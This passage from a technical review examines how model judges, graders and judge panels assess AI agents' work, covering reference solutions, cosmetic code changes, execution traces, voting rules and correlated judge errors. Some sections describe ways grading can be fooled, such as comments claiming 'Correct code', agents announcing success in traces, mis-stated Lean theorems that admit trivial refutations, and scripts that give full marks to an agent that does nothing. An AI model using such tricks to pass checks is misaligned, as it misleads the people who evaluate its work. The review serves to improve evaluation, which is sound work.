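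That adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Judgments about convention are evidently unreliable, and standards may also have changed since those patches were merged. Not all the rejections were about convention, though. Some patches failed to fix the problem and others broke something else, even though they had passed the tests. A rubric that scored only style separately and relied on the tests for everything else would have missed these failures.

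METR also asked the maintainers about 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found valid work on only one of 27 tasks. This suggests fewer false rejections than the experiments with loosened tests do, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be 15%. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge, so they could reject a working patch because they disliked its style. Their verdict therefore has the same flaw as a measure of valid work lost that the merged rubric has for the Total column.

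The conventions in these projects are mostly about documentation, formatting and tests, so an agent can follow them and still solve the problem in a new way. A task can state these conventions as constraints that every solution must meet, and an agent that ignores them should then fail. Unstated conventions can still help a maintainer choose between two correct patches, but they don't determine whether a patch is correct.

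## Controlled experiments on what a model judge is shown

Besides a rubric, a model judge's prompt may contain a reference solution, the agent's own comments or its execution trace, and some judges can also open files and run programs. Experimenters can change one of these while keeping the work the same, so a consistent shift in the verdicts must come from that change. Few of these experiments compare conventional with unconventional work, but several measure how much valid work a judge rejects under each condition.

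### False and correct references

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. Three people marked each answer, and their majority decision counted as the correct mark. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the same answers separately with no solution, with the official solution and with a false solution. Each false solution was the official one with a small change, such as a flipped sign or a number made ten times too large.

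The error in the table is the gap between a judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. For the 652 answers that deserved full marks, it is the share of marks wrongly withheld. The figures use the average of the five models' marks, except the range in the last cell, which covers the individual models.

| What the judges saw | Error on all 1,151 answers | Error on the 652 fully correct answers |
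|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| False solution | 0.316 | about 0.29 to 0.60 |

Showing the judges the official solution cut their overall error by a third. The error did not fall on correct answers, so the whole reduction came from the 499 answers that were not correct, where it fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

The cases in which all five models contradicted the human markers show the same pattern. When the models could see the correct solution, the number of worthless answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, while the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. That rise is too small to mean much, but the number did not fall. One answer given zero was 9.361 yards, where the textbook had 9.4.

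False solutions distorted the marking far more. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. This was partly because the models' instructions told them to compare each answer with the supplied solution and mark strictly, although the core prompt also told them to credit a different method if it was clearly correct. The models also had to give a mark without first writing out their reasoning. In a pilot with one of them, written reasoning reduced the error, so a judge that works through the physics might be better at resisting a false solution.

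An unconventional solution is usually judged against a reference that is correct but different, which is a milder conflict than this one. But the audit of RubricCraft's repairs showed that some references are false.

### Steadier scores

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to reference answers. Li and colleagues had five older models score about 4,800 answers to general instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared the results with human scores. Adding a reference answer labelled as worth 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the models' scores, and generally brought them closer to the human ones. References labelled 1 to 4 tended to move scores towards their own label, so Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark references.

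With the reference, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one set of answers and from 0.55 to 0.63 on the other. The judge took a majority over three runs only when it had the reference, which may explain some of the gain. The physics result doesn't contradict this, because correct solutions improved average agreement there too. Average agreement can improve even when valid work that differs from the reference fares no better.

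Agreement can even improve without any better judgment. In another part of the physics study, the judges marked 55 scripts of short essays. When Yeadon and colleagues added marking guidance and five sample scripts with their marks, the average error fell from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100. Yet the judges' ranking of the scripts had almost no relation to the human ranking, before or after. They had apparently learned what mark an essay usually gets. (The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so no judge could have matched it well.)

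### A reference patch or a written rubric

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), a study of program repair at Google, compared several ways of briefing the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge assessed 115 patches that had all passed a test reproducing the original bug. Three people had agreed that 44 of the patches were valid and 71 were invalid. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

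| What the judge was given | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| The reference patch | 7 (16%) | 29 (41%) |
| A rubric drafted by a model | 15 (34%) | 19 (27%) |
| The same rubric after human editing | 3 (7%) | 22 (31%) |

The judge rejected twice as many valid patches when shown a draft rubric as when shown the reference patch. One likely reason is that a judge can treat a patch as one example of a fix, but must treat a written criterion as a requirement. Engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. In 31 they removed needless requirements, such as "changes must be minimal", and in 10 they loosened criteria that only a near copy of the reference would meet. The median edit was only 14% of the draft's length. With the edited rubrics, the judge accepted 12 more valid patches, but also three more invalid ones.

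This comparison favours the edited rubrics, because the people who labelled the patches used them too, as in DAComp's check of its judge. Every condition in the study included some reference material, so the results can't show whether the reference patch did more harm than good.

Even the edited rubrics mixed conventions with requirements for correctness. In a larger set of 504 patches that passed the bug's test, the judge rejected 219. About 61% of those rejections cited a rubric requirement, which could concern coding style or a preferred way of managing memory. Some of the rejected patches may have fixed the bug in a way the rubric didn't allow.

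### Judges that prefer a certain look

A judge may favour work that looks like the reference even when it isn't shown the reference. Avraham's *All that glitters* describes such a case at AI21 Labs, where a model judge assessed coding agents' patches for SWE-bench tasks. The judge strongly preferred small, clean, focused patches, like the official fixes, to patches that worked but were less polished. AI21 first suspected that the model had memorised the official fixes in training, but the preference persisted on a newer set of tasks free of that problem. A more detailed prompt that put correctness and completeness above brevity and style reduced the preference.

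Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), which dates the post to 14 April, gives no error rates. The prompt is a simple remedy and worth copying, but its value depends on how many valid patches it saved from rejection and how many broken ones it caused to be accepted.

One possible cause is that model judges give higher scores to work that resembles their own. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists this tendency among the known weaknesses of model judges, but it isn't universal. The physics judges gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones in nearly every condition, although human markers scored the two groups alike.

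Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes a judge with nearly the opposite bias. It gave failed patches extra credit when they were structured like a thorough engineer's work. The bias mainly affected failed patches, so it produces more false acceptances than false rejections. The previous judge rewarded economy and this one rewarded thoroughness, but neither quality makes a program work. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges for code, notes that a tiny edit can make correct code wrong, while many correct solutions have little wording in common.

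### Superficial changes to code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the appearance of code affects model judges. For each of five programming languages, they collected 200 programming-contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution, and removed all comments. They then made changes that don't affect a program's behaviour and asked model judges, without a reference, whether the code was correct. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python.

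| Change to the code | Correct code rejected | Incorrect code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 36.5% |
| Comment saying "Correct code" | 11.9% | 48.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 31.2% | 23.5% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 15.7% | 48.2% |
| Eight unused functions added | 10.7% | 53.4% |

Comments describing the wrong task did the most harm to valid programs, raising GPT-4o's false rejection rate on Java from 13.5% to 40.2%. The judge was shown the whole program and could have worked out what the code did, but it seems to have relied on the comments.

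The result for random names is more surprising. Nobody writes code like that, yet the judge rejected less of it, and most of the other judges tended to do the same. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may mistake long, strange names for sophistication. The result is evidence against the idea that judges reject whatever looks unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar methods, because the renamed programs still solved each problem the same way.

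Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of the misleading comments on its false rejection rate from 11 points to 3. But its false rejection rate on unaltered code rose from 20.3% to 36.2%, so it rejected correct programs more often overall. The bias shrank partly because the judge had become stricter with all code.

### Answers, traces and environments

Agents leave a judge more evidence than a program listing does. The agent that set Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the menus is an example. A judge that reads only the final answer learns that the agent says it has finished. A judge that reads the execution trace sees the commands and has to work out whether such an unusual route would succeed. A judge with access to the environment, here the computer as the agent left it, can open Chrome and check the language, so the route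 hardly matters.

Zhuge and colleagues introduced Agent-as-a-Judge, in which the judge investigates for itself. According to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), early tests of such judges were small and mostly about code. Their broader test, *AJ-Bench*, has 516 labelled traces from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the team replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state, which a judge with tools could then inspect.

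Shi and colleagues tested two models both with and without tools, and both judged better with them. GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which penalizes both false positives and false negatives, rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on one kind of database task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5-mini's score with them, so Shi and colleagues' conclusion that judges with tools beat the best judges without them holds only for DeepSeek.

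F1 hides the error that matters most here. If a set has equal numbers of valid and invalid runs, then

F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

where a is the share of valid runs that the judge accepts and b is the share of invalid runs that it accepts. A judge that accepts 60% of the valid runs and no invalid ones scores 0.75. So does a judge that accepts 90% of the valid runs and half of the invalid ones. Accepting everything scores 0.67.

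The formula sets limits on the false rejection rate. The PowerPoint tasks have two traces each, so suppose that half of the 42 runs succeeded. Without tools, GPT-5-mini scored 0.45 on them, so it must have rejected at least 42% of the successful runs, even if it accepted every failed one. With tools it scored 0.76, so it rejected at most 38%. Inspecting the result therefore led it to accept more of the successful runs, though 42 runs are few and the gain could be anywhere from slight to very large.

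Extra turns with the environment improved scores more reliably than extra reasoning. DeepSeek's scores rose as the team allowed it more turns, with the largest gains when the limit was low. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium added about 4 points, but raising it again to high lost 2 of those points. The benchmark leaves out tasks with ambiguous or subjective requirements, so it can't show whether tools would help in a dispute like the airline booking, where everyone agrees on what the agent did.

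### How a trace can mislead a judge

A judge that reads the trace can underrate an unconventional solution if it scores the trace against fixed steps. Suppose a rubric for the Chrome task gives one point each for opening the settings, finding the language page, choosing Korean and ending with Chrome in Korean. The agent that typed commands gets only one point out of four for a perfect result, while an agent that goes through the menus but never applies the change gets three.

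A trace's length can also mislead a judge. Shi and colleagues note that successful runs usually take fewer steps than failed ones, so they chose long successes and short failures to break the pattern. Outside such a benchmark, a judge has some reason to rate a long trace lower, and an agent that reaches the right result by a roundabout route will look lost. But the unused functions in Moon's experiment made code more acceptable, so extra length may also raise a judge's rating. Padding traces with harmless steps, without changing the outcome, would show which effect is stronger.

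A trace also contains the agent's opinion of its own work. In Moon's experiment, adding the comment "Correct code" to Python programs raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate from 49% to 83% for correct programs and from 17% to 42% for incorrect ones. An agent that announces its success at every step may have a similar effect on a judge that reads the whole trace.

One way to avoid these problems is to withhold the trace and show the judge a list of what changed between the starting and final states. The judge then can't penalise the agent for the steps it took, but it also can't detect forbidden steps, such as processing a customer's return without asking for confirmation. A sensible compromise is to judge the result from the final state of the environment and search the trace only for violations of stated rules.

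### Reviewers that can run the code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested judges that had tools but no reference solution. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed 90 patches written by agents for Django tasks, each at low, medium and high effort. The judges could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but did not see the official fix, the hidden tests or the patch-writing agent's messages. The prompt told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Complaints about style went into the feedback and could not affect the verdict.

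All 90 patches had passed the official tests. Shen and colleagues used SWE-ABS's tougher tests and a further check of every label to classify 35 as correct and 55 as wrong. Across the nine settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews (8.6%) but accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 (59%). Raising effort from low to high reduced the share of wrong patches accepted from 67% to 45% for Opus and from 78% to 51% for Haiku.

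The low false rejection rate is encouraging, but it comes partly from leniency. Even the most careful setting missed almost half of the wrong patches, although these were hard cases that had already passed the official tests. Some may not have been wrong, because for 32 of the 55, the issue may not require the behaviour that the tougher test checks. During the label check, Shen and colleagues had already reclassified seven other "wrong" patches as correct because the test required a detail of the official fix, such as a helper function's name.

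In most of the 27 false rejections, the reviewer objected to behaviour that the official fix shares. A reviewer with access to that fix might have dropped the objection, so a reference can sometimes prevent the rejection of valid work as well as cause it. Hiding the fix doesn't guarantee an independent review, since a model may have memorized it in training. When Opus showed signs of having done so, it tended to accept wrong patches. An Opus review costs about 9 cents, so evaluators could afford to have each patch reviewed once without the reference and once with it, and send the disagreements to a person.

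### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can check a method regardless of how unusual it is. For example, a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel does not compare the proof with a reference, so the result depends only on whether the steps are valid, however bizarre or elegant the proof is.

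Unfamiliar ideas can still be at a disadvantage before the kernel checks them. The agent has to write the whole argument in Lean, which takes more work if the argument relies on concepts that nobody has defined there yet. The agent gets no credit for a sound argument that it can't translate into Lean.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the Lean version leaves out the word "positive", an agent can refute it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel will correctly accept the refutation, even though it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem, because anything can be proved from them. Definitions need the same care, because 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

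A reader therefore has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original question, and that the proof adds no assumptions. The second check is easy because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. The reader can do both checks without following the proof, and so without knowing how strange the method is. If a benchmark's author fixes the formal statement in advance, the reader can do the first check before any agent has attempted the problem.

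## Panels of model judges: the arithmetic of voting and measured shared errors

Most agent work can't be checked mechanically the way Lean's kernel checks proofs, so evaluators often ask several model judges and combine their verdicts. Whether this keeps valid but unfamiliar solutions from being rejected depends mainly on the voting rule and on how often the judges make the same mistake.

### Three judges that err independently

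Suppose each of three judges rejects a valid unconventional solution with probability 0.4, and one judge's mistake has no bearing on another's. A majority rejects the solution if two or three judges do:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

Majority voting therefore barely helps. A rule that rejects only when all three judges reject cuts the probability of wrongly rejecting a good solution much further, to 0.4³ = 0.064, but it accepts more bad solutions. If each judge wrongly accepts a bad solution with probability 0.1, this rule accepts it with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, compared with 0.028 for a majority vote.

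| Rule | Valid work rejected, if each judge rejects 40% | Valid work rejected, if each judge rejects 60% | Bad work accepted, if each judge accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Reject only if all three reject | 6.4% | 21.6% | 27.1% |
| Reject if any judge rejects | 78.4% | 93.6% | 0.1% |

When each judge rejects 60% of valid unconventional work, a majority vote is worse than a single judge, and a larger panel is worse still. A majority vote of nine such judges would reject 73% of that work. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for panels, adding voters improves accuracy only if each voter is right more often than not.

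Majority voting can widen the bias against unconventional work even as it reduces wrongful rejections of both conventional and unconventional work. If each of three judges, erring independently, rejects 40% of valid unconventional work and 10% of valid conventional work, one judge's bias is 30 points and the majority's is 35.2 − 2.8 = 32.4 points. The gap grows because voting reduces errors more where the judges are already more accurate. Requiring unanimity to reject reduces the bias to about 6 points.

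### The effective number of judges

If all the judges err together, every rule in the table gives the same result as one judge, and voting changes nothing. Between that extreme and independence, the usual measure is the correlation ρ between judges' errors, which is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. A panel of n judges then carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

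independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. It assumes that all judges have the same error rate and that every pair has the same correlation. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent judges.

The effective number measures only how noisy the panel's average is, so the nine independent judges still have an effective number of nine, even though their majority vote would reject 73% of valid unconventional work.

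### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

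Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade the others. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A panel may similarly underrate a valid method that none of its judges would have found, although a judge that reads the reasoning has more evidence than one that only compares answers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong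 9.1% of the time.

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on that set (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others, though finding the best judge takes labelled data. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People often disagree on the items in these sets, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two on a test where judges chose the better of two responses and the answers were less disputed.

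Strong judges may share more errors than weak ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

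A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better panel. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges sensitive to answer order had strongly backed the same response. This made the majority wrong on nearly all of those pairs, yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, making the panel look more independent.

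Adding a different kind of model to the panel may not help either. *Typed decision models* return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that their errors were correlated with those of language models, and that both tended to give work lower scores than human raters did. One possible cause it gives is a shared tendency to avoid the top levels of a rubric. Aggarwal and Hu's two-judge rule, which did no better than Claude alone, is a smaller example of shared errors.

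To model such correlations, suppose that three judges give one shared verdict on a fraction ρ of solutions and vote independently on the rest. If ρ = 0.56 and rejection requires a unanimous vote, the panel rejects 25% of valid unconventional work and accepts 17.5% of bad work. With fully independent votes, those figures would be 6.4% and 27%. At the same ρ, a majority rule rejects 38% of the valid work, so requiring unanimity still helps, but much less than it would if the judges voted independently.

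None of these studies measured how judges' errors correlate on valid unconventional work, and the closest evidence concerns ordinary true statements. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge short factual claims without sources. In the set where half of the claims had an altered number, the published rates imply that all three judges rejected the same 24% or so of the true claims. Independent judges with the same average rejection rate would all have rejected at most 10%. Judges therefore share false rejections, at least when they are small models judging without sources.

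### Fourteen lenient judges in Singapore

Many studies find that model judges accept too much rather than reject too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged all the feedback, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 90% of the time.

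A majority vote of 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues proposed a *minority veto*, which marks feedback invalid if at least four of the judges object. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and no threshold could have caught all the invalid feedback, because none of the judges objected to about a quarter of it.

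The veto is riskier for unfamiliar work. If each of 14 independent judges rejected a valid unconventional solution with probability 0.4, at least four would object 88% of the time. The AICET team's own summary, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes feedback with a few objections as "suspect". Marking a solution as suspect is a better use of the rule than rejecting it, since the solution can still be tested or reviewed by a person.

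Their second remedy, a regression, corrects the judges' overall approval rates. If a share g of a model's output is valid, and a judge recognises a share t of valid output and catches a share s of invalid output, the judge's approval rate should be

P = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − s)

With t = 0.96 and s = 0.25, an approval rate of 94% implies that g is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. The division multiplies any error in the approval rate almost fivefold, so Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all 14 judges and 14 models at once and used the human labels to constrain the fit. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points, compared with a maximum error of 2.8 points for the veto. Without labels, the error reached 15.8 points.

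The regression estimates how much of a model's output is valid but can't identify which items are. It also assumes that a judge recognises the same share of valid work from every model, which fails if some models work in unusual ways. Suppose everything an agent submits is valid, but a fifth of it is unconventional, and the judge accepts 96% of the conventional work but only 60% of the rest. The judge approves 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 60% = 88.8% of the work. The formula then estimates that only 66% is valid, because its correction for lenience counts the extra rejections as evidence of invalid work and magnifies their effect.

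### How lenience and harshness coexist

A judge can have a high average acceptance rate for valid work and still reject much of the valid work in a small group. If 5% of valid work is unconventional, a judge that accepts 98% of the conventional work and 60% of the unconventional work accepts 96.1% overall, which would look excellent in the Singapore study.

There are signs of this in mathematics. *SLMJury* (2026) found that its three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers, but the correct solutions they rejected included some with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared model judges with a method that scores solutions by their consequences. The judges scored wrong solutions and correct model-written solutions higher than this method did, but scored correct human-written solutions lower. Some judges are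 strict in general. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used in training, describes a grader that accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, close to the rate in the voting example.

The two errors can also have separate causes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), when judges accepted a wrong answer, it was usually because they had checked too little. On grid-pattern puzzles, at least 89% of false acceptances came from judges that reran the worked examples for a proposed rule but never tried the rule on the held-out test grid. False rejections came from judges that reasoned about the answer but made a mistake, such as working out a slightly different rule. The same judge could make both errors, accepting familiar-looking work with too little checking and rejecting an unfamiliar solution because of faulty reasoning.

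Judges can reject valid solutions and accept invalid ones for the same reason. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level proofs, includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. On one of them, model judges took marks off solutions that gave a valid counterexample. On another, nearly every frontier judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to "proofs" that relied on invented algebra, while human markers gave them 0. In both cases the judges favoured solutions that did what the prompt asked. Making such judges stricter would not necessarily stop them from marking down valid counterexamples.

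### Hiding information from a model judge

Evaluators can hide the author, the reference solution and other judges' scores from a model judge. Hiding the author removes an irrelevant cue and has almost no downside. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested cues such as a famous model's name, a fake citation and a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. Language models released in 2026 were less biased than typed decision models, but the same prompts tended to mislead both.

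*Bias in the Loop* found that judges of code favoured an option more when it came with a claim of authority or a note that it had been refined, even though the code itself hadn't changed. Accuracy rose when that option was correct and fell when it wasn't. Evaluators should therefore remove an attempt's history as well as its author's name.

Blinding can't hide cues that are part of the work itself, such as its tone or an unfamiliar method. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. It is less clear whether to hide the reference solution, since references prevent some false rejections and cause others.

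The case for hiding earlier scores is stronger. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. About 185,000 of the 192,000 attempted evaluations produced usable scores.

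Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier failing score and an attempt number. The share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 points for GPT-4.1, although two of the Llama models showed no clear change. The effect on scores was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points on average, compared with roughly 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Because the judges saw both the score and the attempt number, the experiment doesn't show that the score alone was responsible. It also tested only failing scores, so it can't show whether high scores would raise later ones.

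Agents often revise and resubmit rejected work, and a judge that sees the first score may repeat the first judge's mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues found something similar in 222 messages that a company's classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing the label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. For a second set of messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label cut its accuracy by about 8 points, and a warning to ignore such information removed the drop. A similar warning did not reduce the effect when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, so leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is safer than telling the judge to ignore them.

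### Matching the rule to the cost of error

With the independent judges from the first example, requiring a unanimous vote to reject, rather than a majority, saves about 29 of every 100 valid unconventional solutions but also accepts about 24 more of every 100 bad ones. If half of the unconventional submissions are valid, the switch is worthwhile when losing a valid solution is at least 0.84 times as harmful as accepting a bad one. If only a tenth are valid, losing one must be at least about 7.6 times as harmful.

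The lenient (champion) rule accepts work on one favourable verdict, so it suits a first screening that leads to a closer check. A veto suits work that goes straight into use and could do serious harm, such as a change to a payment system. A majority is a reasonable compromise when wrongly accepting work and wrongly rejecting it are about equally harmful, provided each judge accepts well over half of valid unfamiliar work.

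When valid solutions are rare and experts' time is short, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, recommend capping the share of valid solutions lost and then rejecting as many invalid ones as possible. The number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

where p is the share of submissions that are valid, r is the share of invalid ones rejected and f is the false rejection rate. On university contest problems, with f capped at 5%, 16 votes by one model rejected 38% of the invalid solutions. If 5% of submissions were valid, an expert would read about 13 for each valid one. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping.

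Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, raised the rejection rate to 70%, which would cut the expert's reading to about seven solutions. It asks a model to propose specific errors in different parts of a solution, then asks separately whether each error is real and serious. It rejects the solution only if this second step confirms an error. That should suit unconventional work, because a judge could not reject a method just for being strange. But Nie and colleagues did not test unconventional solutions separately, and they chose the cut-off using the same solutions on which they reported results. When no false rejections were allowed, the version without extra training rejected nothing on these problems.

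Split votes are the obvious cases to send to a person. In Kohli's main test, the judges disagreed on 68% of the items, and those items contained about 90% of the majority's errors, so reviewing them could catch most errors but would be a lot of work. With three independent judges at the original error rates, a person who settled every split vote correctly would cut false rejections to 6.4% and false acceptances to 0.1%. With the shared verdicts described earlier, the rates would be 25% and 5.6%.

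The remaining errors are unanimous, so checking for disagreement can't find them. In Zhou and Lin's test with altered numbers, the majority accepted 43% of the false claims. Rechecking the split votes against trusted sources reduced this to 20%, but didn't recover the 24% of true claims that all three judges had rejected. Zhou and Lin's own method rechecks every claim the majority accepts, which eliminated false acceptances in that test but left 42% of the true claims rejected.

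To protect unconventional work, evaluators need to recheck rejections. A person should review the split votes, as well as any unanimous rejection where no judge can name an error that is confirmed by a test or a second judge. They should also review a random sample of the remaining unanimous rejections. If a sample of 100 contained no valid solutions, evaluators could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the remaining rejections were mistaken.

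## Testing and correcting judges with sets of known valid unconventional solutions

A random sample of rejections shows how much valid work a judge wrongly rejects, but it may include few or no unconventional solutions. Evaluators can collect valid unconventional solutions in a calibration set to measure a judge's bias against them and correct for it.

### Where the solutions come from

Valid solutions that a grader has already rejected are the easiest to find. The audits by Dong and colleagues and in *Agentic Reward Modeling* provide some computer-use runs. Regrading provides patches, but someone has to check them first.

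However, some grader wrongly rejected each of these solutions, so they are a biased sample. A judge similar to that grader will look worse on them than it really is, and a judge tested on its own past rejections would score zero. The set also needs solutions chosen without regard to any grader's verdict. For AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues collected attempts at the same task by different models. They also converted some of the runs to a common format so that one model's style would not sway the judge.

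Evaluators can also construct test solutions by altering a reference solution. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-Bench, the benchmark behind the dispute over the cabin upgrade. It removed a step or changed a value to create near-misses, which should fail, and added something harmless, such as an extra lookup, to create equivalents, which should pass. The benchmark's scripts accepted every equivalent, but they also accepted at least one near-miss on 33 tasks. On 23 airline tasks, they gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

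These scripts accept all the equivalent solutions, but those solutions barely differ from the reference, as is also true of some equivalent patches in SWE-ABS. Constructed solutions also need to include some that reach the same result in different ways, to test whether the scripts reject valid work that differs more.

### Deciding what is valid and what is unusual

Where no test or proof checker can settle whether a solution is valid, experts have to decide without seeing the verdict of the judge being tested. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges the mistake of displaying the judge's verdict on its labelling form, which biases people's answers towards that verdict.

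Experts also disagree. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, compared a model judge with five people on 100 runs. The people were unanimous on 68 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 67. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of the people had also objected to. Evaluators should report contested cases, such as the airline booking, separately, because counting them as ordinary errors would blame the judge for disputes about the task.

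Different people should rate how unusual each method is, without knowing whether the solution is valid. Otherwise they may call a solution strange because it failed. Part of the rating can be a count. If 19 of 20 independent attempts at a task use the menus and one uses typed commands, typing commands is unusual for that task. Raters also have to separate inventive differences from trivial differences in name or format.

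The set needs four kinds of solution. For the task of setting Chrome's language to Korean, they might be these.

| | Conventional method | Unconventional method |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Chooses Korean in the settings menu and applies it | Types commands that make the same change |
| **Invalid** | Chooses Korean but never applies it | Types commands that change another user's settings |

A judge that accepts everything would score perfectly on a set of only valid unconventional solutions, so the set should also include invalid ones. Conventional solutions should be included to show whether a judge is biased against unconventional solutions or strict with all solutions. They should match the unconventional ones in task, length and difficulty as closely as possible. Otherwise, a judge that rejects long traces could appear biased against unconventional methods.

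Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the test cases in *VerifierBench* would catch a grader that always accepts, one that always rejects, and one that accepts only the reference solution. This check takes little effort and could be used with any set of known valid unconventional solutions.

### Correcting a pass rate

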